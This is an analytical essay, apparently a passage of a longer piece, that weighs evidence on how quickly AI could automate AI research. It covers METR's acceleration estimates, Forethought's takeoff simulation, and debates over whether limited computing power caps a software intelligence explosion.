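This makes it easier to defend acceleration, but not a short time limit, because the extra loops are delayed by the time it takes to build new chips and factories. The six-year figure also comes from one set of assumptions, and Davidson and colleagues do not show that slower automation is impossible.

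### How far automation has come

Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright reached this figure by dividing the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain to be automated.

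Other measures give a very different impression. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Yet in August people still directly supervised or did almost three quarters of the research work. Writing code is only part of research, and people can still decide what the code should do and check whether it works. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

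Automation has already made progress faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the difference to AI's help with research. This is similar to the result from Davidson's formulas, which imply that automating 26% of research tasks should multiply research output by 1.35 to 2.5. The comparison is loose because progress rises by less than output when researchers duplicate effort, and because AI also helps people with tasks it can't do alone.

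METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. So outside researchers can't fully check the twofold estimate. They also can't tell from the estimate how much of the acceleration would continue if computing power stopped growing.

Earlier in the year, people had disagreed about whether acceleration on this scale could come before full automation. METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. METR also considered the report's staff survey weak evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk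 report had understated the acceleration.

The time horizons METR measures have also been growing faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. If that growth rate continued until mid-2028, AI would have a horizon of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues reach a similar result from slightly older data, and tentatively suggest that AI could do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

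An AI with a six-month horizon would succeed only half the time on six-month tasks, and those tasks would be tidier than most research, so it could not necessarily do all AI research. Tadepalli notes that METR scores the tasks in its earlier test collection on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and that the average score is only 3.2. Those tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, while a researcher may spend months finding out which problem to solve. The longest task in the sample that Tadepalli used to estimate how research time is distributed took people 18.5 hours. AI's horizon is already 27 hours, so we have no direct data on how much research takes longer than that.

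In November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. A company can meet this threshold by observing a sufficient speed-up or by expecting one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore evidence of what a well-informed company expects, not a second measurement of acceleration in addition to METR's.

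### How much longer could automation take?

Two data points fit many different curves, so the rise from 1% to 26% in five months doesn't establish that full automation is close. The table shows how long after August 2026 AI would be doing 99% of Anthropic's research work if various simple patterns continued.

| Pattern that continues | Time to 99% |
|---|---|
| AI's share grows by the same factor each month | 2 months |
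| AI's share follows a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve | 8 months |
| AI's share grows by five percentage points a month | 15 months |
| The human share shrinks by the same percentage each month | 6 years |

The first pattern would have raised AI's share to 99% by the end of October, but in November Lifland and colleagues were still forecasting that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive in 2027. The other three remain possible. The last one matches Tadepalli's assumption that AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining work with each doubling of the time horizon. Anthropic's human share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, or by about 6% a month. With METR's latest doubling time, Tadepalli's central estimate implies a fall to about 28%.

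This doesn't necessarily refute the estimate. Tadepalli's calculation concerns tasks at which AI succeeds half the time, and a company needs a much higher success rate before it will leave AI to work with little supervision. The company may also take months to change how its staff work, and then catch up quickly. But the difference shows that a rapidly growing time horizon doesn't guarantee an equally rapid fall in the work left for people.

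METR's twofold acceleration suggests another limit. If effective compute were now growing by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, twice Forethought's recent pace, AI would cross even Davidson's largest plausible gap of eight orders of magnitude within three years and four months. But METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, and faster improvement on those may not mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast. Growth in computing power, which contributes to this pace, could also slow before AI learns the last tasks.

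Companies will also decide how quickly to hand over the remaining work. Cunningham and colleagues say that future versions of their model should account for the decision to automate AI research. Competition gives companies a strong reason to let AI do whatever it can. But a company might keep people in charge of choosing research directions or approving large training runs because it doesn't trust its AI or a regulator requires it. The first interval could then continue long after AI became able to do all the work.

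## How fast would progress be once AI research is fully automated?

Even if r is somewhat below 1, software could double twenty times within a year of full automation if research starts fast enough. The length of takeoff then depends mainly on the initial speed-up and on how much further software can improve. Nobody has measured either quantity, and most published figures come from small surveys and guesswork.

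### Estimating the initial speed-up

The speed-up depends on what "full automation" means. A company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI, which would hardly increase the amount of research, or with a million far better ones. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour.

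A company that trains leading models also has the chips to run many copies of them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates that a leading company could run 200,000 AI researchers in 2027 on 5% of its computing power. But the first AI that can do every research task might be slow or expensive to run. In that case, full automation would arrive before the 900-fold increase in labour, and a bound that starts at full automation would have to include the time between the two.

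The most direct way to estimate the speed-up is to ask researchers. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the pace of AI progress in a scenario with the same 900-fold increase. Their answers ranged from about 2 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of 5. Forethought attributes only half of recent progress to software, so it converts this average into a tenfold software speed-up. The same five people also estimated individual gains, such as those from fewer bugs and smaller experiments. Multiplying those gains together implied a 28-fold software speed-up, nearly three times the tenfold figure based on their direct answers.

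Another approach is to estimate how much a shortage of computing power would slow researchers down. If everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast, they would have one-thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose experiments need more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Working 30 times as fast, with 22% as much progress per hour of work, gives a speed-up of about 7. They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would triple this to about 21. If they had used the original 60%, the speed-up before the tripling would have been about 14.

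Kokotajlo and Lifland also listed specific gains from an AI that matches the best human coders but leaves people to choose the experiments:

- The company could concentrate its chips on its most valuable project, because they would no longer sit idle while people write code (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
- It could look for ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- AI could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
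- Experiments could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They lowered the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and settled on a fivefold speed-up. When they applied the same method to AI that matches the best researchers, they got a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high, so they used 25-fold instead, close to what they got from surveys. The 417-fold result is a good reason to distrust the fivefold figure too, because the method multiplies many guesses together, which compounds any optimism in them.

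Forethought also suggests imagining the reverse of automation, with a leading laboratory cut to one-thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking one-thirtieth as fast. If its progress would almost stop, perhaps a large increase in labour would speed progress up a lot. But this laboratory would leave most of its chips idle, while one with 900 times as much labour would have to split the same chips among far more researchers. We therefore can't infer how much adding labour would speed up progress from how much removing it would slow progress down.

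We can calculate the speed-up from the growth law by choosing values for its exponents. If labour accounts for half of research progress and λ is 0.6, as in Forethought's median case, making every researcher 30 times as fast multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because some effort is duplicated. The two changes together make progress about 15 times as fast.

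| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey of five researchers, direct answer | 10 |
| Same survey, separate gains multiplied | 28 |
| Progress with less computing power per researcher | 21 |
| List of specific gains, for AI that matches only the best coders | 5 |
| Growth law with Forethought's median exponents | 15 |

Forethought's median speed-up of 8x is lower than most of these estimates because weaker AI will have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation. Its range of 2x to 32x is a judgement based on all the methods together, and none of them shows that the speed-up must be at least 2x.

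Evidence from companies now gives some support to the low end. METR's report found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers that software progress must have become two to three times as fast, since training compute was not growing any faster. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up easy improvements faster. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

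If these figures are right, software progress has already sped up by as much as Forethought's minimum, before full automation. However, Cotra's tenfold estimate assumes the formula we want to test, and staff may misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing, while Forethought's scenario holds it fixed.

### Faster progress without accelerating returns

If hardware is fixed and r is below 1, the initial speed-up gradually fades. If computing power keeps growing, full automation can make progress permanently faster, even though the feedback loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

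To see why, include experiments in the growth law by replacing L with L^α C^(1−α), where C is computing power and α is labour's share of research. Progress is steady when better research inputs exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Writing gS, gL and gC for the growth rates of software, labour and computing power, this means

gS = r(α gL + (1 − α) gC)

In this equation, r is the return to labour and computing power together. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 is for αr, the return to labour alone.

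While people do the research, gL depends on hiring. After full automation, every improvement in software adds AI labour. A 1% improvement from any outside cause therefore brings a further improvement of αr%, which brings another of (αr)²%, and so on. If αr is below 1, the total is

1 + αr + (αr)² + … = 1/(1 − αr)

The loop doubles the growth rate if αr is one half, triples it if αr is two thirds, and multiplies it by ten if αr is 0.9. When αr reaches 1, the series no longer has a finite sum and progress accelerates.

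New chips also help more than they used to, because a company can use them to run more AI researchers and train smarter ones. Suppose staff used to grow as fast as computing power, but each doubling of computing power now quadruples AI labour. If α is one half, the outside contribution to growth becomes 1.5 times as large. If αr is two thirds, the loop then triples that contribution, so software progress is 4.5 times as fast as before. Overall AI progress is a little under three times as fast, because the half that comes directly from computing power hasn't sped up. If αr is only one half, software progress is three times as fast and overall progress is twice as fast.

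Progress settles at these speeds, slowing towards them if the initial speed-up is larger and accelerating towards them if it is smaller. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, the feedback loop is slightly too weak for an explosion, but the year after full automation still brings a little over two years' worth of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise expects automation to make AI progress much faster even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards.

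A lasting increase of this kind could provide the minimum speed needed for a bounding argument. If software doubled every three months before automation, a 4.5-fold increase would guarantee twenty doublings in a little over 13 months, and a threefold increase would guarantee them in 20 months. But the speed at which progress settles is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If that rate halves, so does the speed, and if computing power stops growing, progress eventually slows toward zero. Computing power may well be growing more slowly by the time AI automates research than it is now.

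### Could fully automated research still be slow?

Fully automated AI research might still not be fast. Current models gain most of their deeper skills when a company trains a new version. Between versions, a model can reason perhaps 200 times as fast as a person, but only with the skills it already has. If a hard research problem requires a long series of lessons, each building on the last, an AI might have to wait for a new version to learn each one, whereas people learn them as they work. Research would then advance at the pace of new versions, however fast each model could think.

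An AI that can fully automate research with existing methods might also be good at inventing better ones, including a way to learn faster. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicts that AI's inefficient learning will disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates dramatically. That could well happen, but a bounding argument can't use his prediction as a premise, because the prediction already assumes dramatic acceleration.

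Forethought's scenario rules out slow learning by definition, since its AIs match the researchers they replace and think 30 times as fast. Full automation ordinarily requires only that AI can do all the work. Establishing a minimum initial speed-up would therefore require showing that the first AI able to do all the work also learns quickly enough.

### How far could software improve?

The initial speed-up sets the starting speed, and the effective limits of software determine how long progress can continue. Forethought estimates these limits by comparing AI training with human learning, and then human learning with the best any system could do.

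The human brain performs roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that AI able to automate research will take about 10^28 operations to train, so software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Because both figures are uncertain, Forethought gives a range of 100 to 1 million times. It then guesses how far the best possible software could surpass human learning.

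| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Fewer physical constraints on how the brain works | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better way of learning | 3 to 30 times |
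| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times |

The top row has the clearest basis. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. Language models train most efficiently with about twenty pieces of data per adjustable connection. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller brain trained on more data could reach human ability with less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. Forethought accepts that the best ratio of data to connections might be completely different for brains.

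The low guesses multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ones to fourteen. Forethought cut the fourteen to ten because that figure seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. After adding the gap between AI and human learning, Forethought puts the effective limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

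Critics asked why a fundamentally better way of learning should bring a 3- to 30-fold improvement rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one. The known physical limits of computation hardly constrain the answer. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the ranges came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and agreed that this range was especially ungrounded. He also accepted that the true uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the range in the model.

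Historical evidence doesn't settle the question either. Forethought notes that the largest well-documented gain in AI training efficiency is about a hundredfold over three years. But that figure measures the reduction in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas the effective limits concern how much more ability the same computing power can produce. The cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so improvements of this size do sometimes happen in other technologies.

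### Forethought's simulation

Forethought combined these estimates in a simulation, drawing thousands of combinations of inputs at random and following the doublings of software in each. It held computing power fixed and had r fall to zero at the effective limits. The inputs ranged from 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, 0.4 to 3.6 for r, 0.15 to 0.6 for p, and 6 to 16 years of progress for the distance to the effective limits, with a median of 11 years.

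Forethought reached its median of 1.2 for r by adjusting the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. It doubled that estimate because efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowered r to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for ideas that work only on larger computers, and to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. The starting estimate is a measurement, but most of the adjustments are judgements, and every adjustment changes r by more than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

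The results count how many years of recent AI progress fit into a short period after full automation:

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model, but this time progress would start from AI that matches top experts in AI research. Forethought rounds the results for a single year to 60% and 20%.

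A hand calculation largely explains these figures. Software has produced only about half of recent progress, so to deliver three years' worth of overall progress alone, it has to make six years' worth of its usual gains, or 24 doublings. At a constant pace, 24 doublings fit into a year if the initial speed-up is at least sixfold. The median speed-up is eightfold and the median r is just above 1, so the chance of three years' progress in one year is a little better than even. With every input at its median, software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which is a little over four years' worth of overall progress.

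Ten years of progress takes 80 doublings, and the median effective limits are only 88 doublings away. In the model, r has fallen to about 0.1 by the 80th doubling, and progress has become very slow. Ten years of progress therefore fits into one year only in simulations where the limits are far enough away and r starts high enough. If r stayed constant until software reached its limits, instead of falling gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year would rise from 18% to about a third.

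Forethought also simulated automation that builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. That rise comes from different inputs. The gradual version starts at an earlier stage, so Forethought gave it a higher r, with a median of 1.7, and set its limits 9 to 19 years away. With the original inputs, gradual automation would slow takeoff. Accounting for the time needed to retrain models hardly changed the results.

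### The missing thirty-year jump

Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recent progress, and could be more than 10 times as fast, but "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift". This upper bound follows almost entirely from the assumed effective limits. Thirty years of progress in one year would require thirty orders of magnitude of improvement, and the model allows at most sixteen, so no initial speed-up or value of r could produce it.

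The claim also applies only to progress over a whole year. In the simulation, there is a 12% chance of ten years of progress in four months, which is 30 times the recent pace. A short burst at this speed could complete a takeoff. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A millionfold increase is only six years of progress at the recent pace.

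More distant limits make the fastest outcomes more likely. When Davidson reran the simulation with software able to surpass human learning by up to sixteen orders of magnitude instead of ten, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The distance to the limits, which is the most speculative input, therefore matters less than r and the initial speed-up to whether takeoff must be at least moderately fast.

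Those two inputs allow a slow takeoff. If we set the initial speed-up to 2, r to 0.4 and p to 0.6, with the nearest effective limits, the first three doublings take nearly ten months and the fourth takes about ten more. Software would then improve more slowly in the first year after full automation than it did before, when it was doubling four times a year. Forethought's ranges include this case, but they also include one where every input is at its highest and twenty doublings take about eleven days.

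Some readers objected that a long paper with growth equations and a random simulation looks far more rigorous than its inputs justify. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code and that precise assumptions are easier for others to check and change. But he removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as showing how big an intelligence explosion would be. The paper says that its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". The simulation helps show which assumptions matter, as the rerun with more distant limits did, but running it thousands of times adds no evidence about whether those assumptions are right.

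### Why forecasts of takeoff differ

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI that takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the accompanying takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need for each step on fixed hardware, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. They guessed that people would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human researchers to AI vastly better at research, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence.

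At a constant 25-fold speed-up, those 114 years of work would take about four and a half years. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the speed-up to reach 250 and then 2,000 as AI improved, which cuts the time to about half a year. Their short takeoff therefore depends on AI becoming far better than people at choosing which experiments to run, because faster coding alone would soon run into other bottlenecks. Part of their evidence was a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose staff were all average. It is a large extrapolation from that estimate to AI far better than the best human.

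One forecast, which starts from AI that matches the best coders in March 2027, gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than that median.

The forecasts have changed a lot since then. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

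The large change in November came from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. They then used several methods to forecast full automation. Extrapolating the share of research that AI does at Anthropic gave late 2027, while extrapolating how much staff say AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027.

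Most of these methods estimate when AI will be able to do all the research, and provide little evidence about how long takeoff lasts after that. One exception is a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress accelerates on fixed hardware. The measured acceleration is therefore the main reason for the earlier date of full automation, while a short takeoff afterwards still depends on strong feedback.

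Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same report. He thinks it shows that better AI provides much more research labour than he had expected, but gives only slight evidence that extra labour can overcome a shortage of computing power. A shortage could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also accepts much of the evidence but puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

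Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Stockfish estimate of r, expects a longer wait. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He traced most of the disagreement to whether AI can keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Forethought describes earlier work in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that such an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. On that view, feedback could produce a burst of progress that ends long before superintelligence.

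Neither probability gives a time limit, since even Kokotajlo's leaves a substantial chance of no explosion within three years, and so does the average of the two. Even a forecast that gave a slow takeoff only a small chance would be only as reliable as the model behind it. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that progress was at least that fast.

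## Does limited computing power cap the speed of takeoff?

The formula L^α C^(1−α), which combines labour with computing power, implies that enough extra labour can make research arbitrarily fast, even with a fixed number of chips. This is optimistic, and critics of the software intelligence explosion doubt it. Researchers usually have to test their ideas, and those tests need chips, which better software does not supply. If thinking can only partly replace experiments, a fixed number of chips limits the speed of research, however many AI researchers a company has.

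### How the ceiling arises

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back. If σ is 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding computing power achieves nothing.

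The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

R = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is research output, L is labour and C is computing power for experiments, all set to 1 at the start. The weight α is labour's initial share of research, and ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. If labour and computing power are complements, ρ is negative. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes L^α C^(1−α).

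Now hold C at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves only the term for computing power. Research output therefore approaches, but never exceeds,

(1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5, this ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, about 5.7 when ρ is −0.4, and 32 when ρ is −0.2. As ρ approaches 0, the ceiling rises without limit.

| ρ | σ | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Minimum time for twenty doublings |
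|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 2 weeks |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 15 months |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 7 years |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 20 years |

The last column assumes research runs at its ceiling from the first day. Software doubles every three months before automation, and each doubling slows further progress by about 16%, as Forethought's median values imply.

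The ceiling is also sensitive to α, computing power's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put this share at about two thirds instead of one half, which lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2. Duplicated effort lowers it further. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold increase in research input makes progress only eight times as fast.

### An estimate from factories

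Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a low ceiling in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. A study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, which implies a ceiling of about five. Erdil and Barnett concluded that with an elasticity this low, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

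They didn't publish the calculation, but the formula gives a similar answer. When ρ is negative, labour's share of research falls as labour becomes more abundant, and r falls with it. If r is 1.2 when labour's share is one half, r drops below 1 when that share falls to about 42%. At an elasticity of 0.7, that happens once labour has slightly more than doubled.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a newer estimate for the United States that is no higher. Its range of 0.5 to 0.7 is equivalent to ceilings of two to five, but the paper cautions that the range describes traditional capital, not AI.

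Among the software fields that Erdil and Barnett compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest progress, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though Erdil and Barnett accepted that it doesn't show how far thinking could replace experiments. They also argued that decades of better programming tools had automated much research work without dramatic acceleration. That argument has weakened since METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic's computing power was growing at the time, and a twofold speed-up is compatible with every ceiling in the table.

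They described their own evidence as low-quality and did not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. They concluded that people should treat a software explosion as unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100, but he doubted that these estimates apply to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while full automation could change it by a factor of a thousand or more.

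Estimates over longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that make better use of whatever is abundant. This takes years in most industries, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems possible unless finding a better way of working itself takes many experiments.

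The economic estimates also cover only an increase in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Smarter researchers can save computing power by running smaller tests, designing them better and stopping failures early, which has no obvious equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on thinking through what abundant labour could do and asking AI researchers about it, so it is no firmer than the surveys of the initial speed-up.

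His most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the ceiling on research output would rise as fast as software improved. Labour and experiments then grow together, and in the formula, doubling both doubles research output whatever the value of ρ.

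A sceptic can answer that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the training runs for leading models. Companies use more efficient software to train better models rather than to train the same models on fewer chips, so the number of large experiments they can run stays the same. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. But the research workforce grew a great deal over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of a growing shortage of experiments.

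Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He conceded that Forethought's earlier work, which set ρ to 0, was probably a little too optimistic. But he thought any value between −0.2 and 0 would make little difference until labour had grown by far more than a thousandfold.

That is doubtful at the lower end of his range. With a thousand times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. The effect on the feedback loop is larger still. Forethought's scenario for full automation multiplies labour by 900. With ρ at −0.2, labour's share of research would fall from 50% to about 20%, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.5. Research would start fast but slow down with every doubling instead of accelerating. Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut to r also assumes that labour's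 share stays constant, so a negative ρ would make that cut deeper.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory estimates with ones based on data from AI companies. Their data has 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research it wanted to do. This let them estimate the elasticity from how the mix changed with wages and the price of computing power.

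In the raw-compute model, any computing power is equally useful for research, whatever the size of the leading models. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing power, and limited computing power puts no ceiling on research. In the frontier-experiment model, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its leading models. This number is the company's research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

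The two models give different results because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as expected if it can substitute for researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent more on experiments relative to wages, which makes sense if researchers can't do without them.

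Whether an explosion is possible depends on the model. If labour and computing power are substitutes, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple growth law. If they are complements, Whitfill and Wu show that progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if improvements get easier to find as software advances (β below 0). In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

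There is some statistical evidence against the raw-compute model. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The raw-compute result is also less stable. It drops to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when only data from 2020 onwards is used, so the true value could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, they got 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. Even then, the ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting speed if α is 0.5.

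The frontier-experiment model, however, depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research. Instead, they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different breakdown for the same company and year, in which final training runs took 10% of research and development computing and experiments took 90%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate if it were the same every year, but outsiders don't know whether it was.

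Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest a cheaper version of the experiment with randomised budgets, in which AI systems replace human researchers. Chan and colleagues also think the question needs more data. They accept that the limited evidence rules out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say nobody has established that experiments must.

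### Can small experiments replace large ones?

A company that can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But human researchers already use small experiments, so their current pace includes that gain. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage of this kind, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. To keep raising the limit that computing power puts on the speed of progress, AI researchers would have to learn from experiments that keep getting smaller relative to the leading models.

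Researchers have sometimes predicted the results of large experiments well from small ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. It also explains that large experiments are still needed, because small ones alone cannot show whether their results will hold at a larger scale.

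Past breakthroughs give less reason to think that small experiments would be enough. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reviewed earlier improvements to language models and tested several on a model with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that help at any size together cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only in large models. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the total historical gain came from ideas whose benefits appear only with large amounts of computing power.

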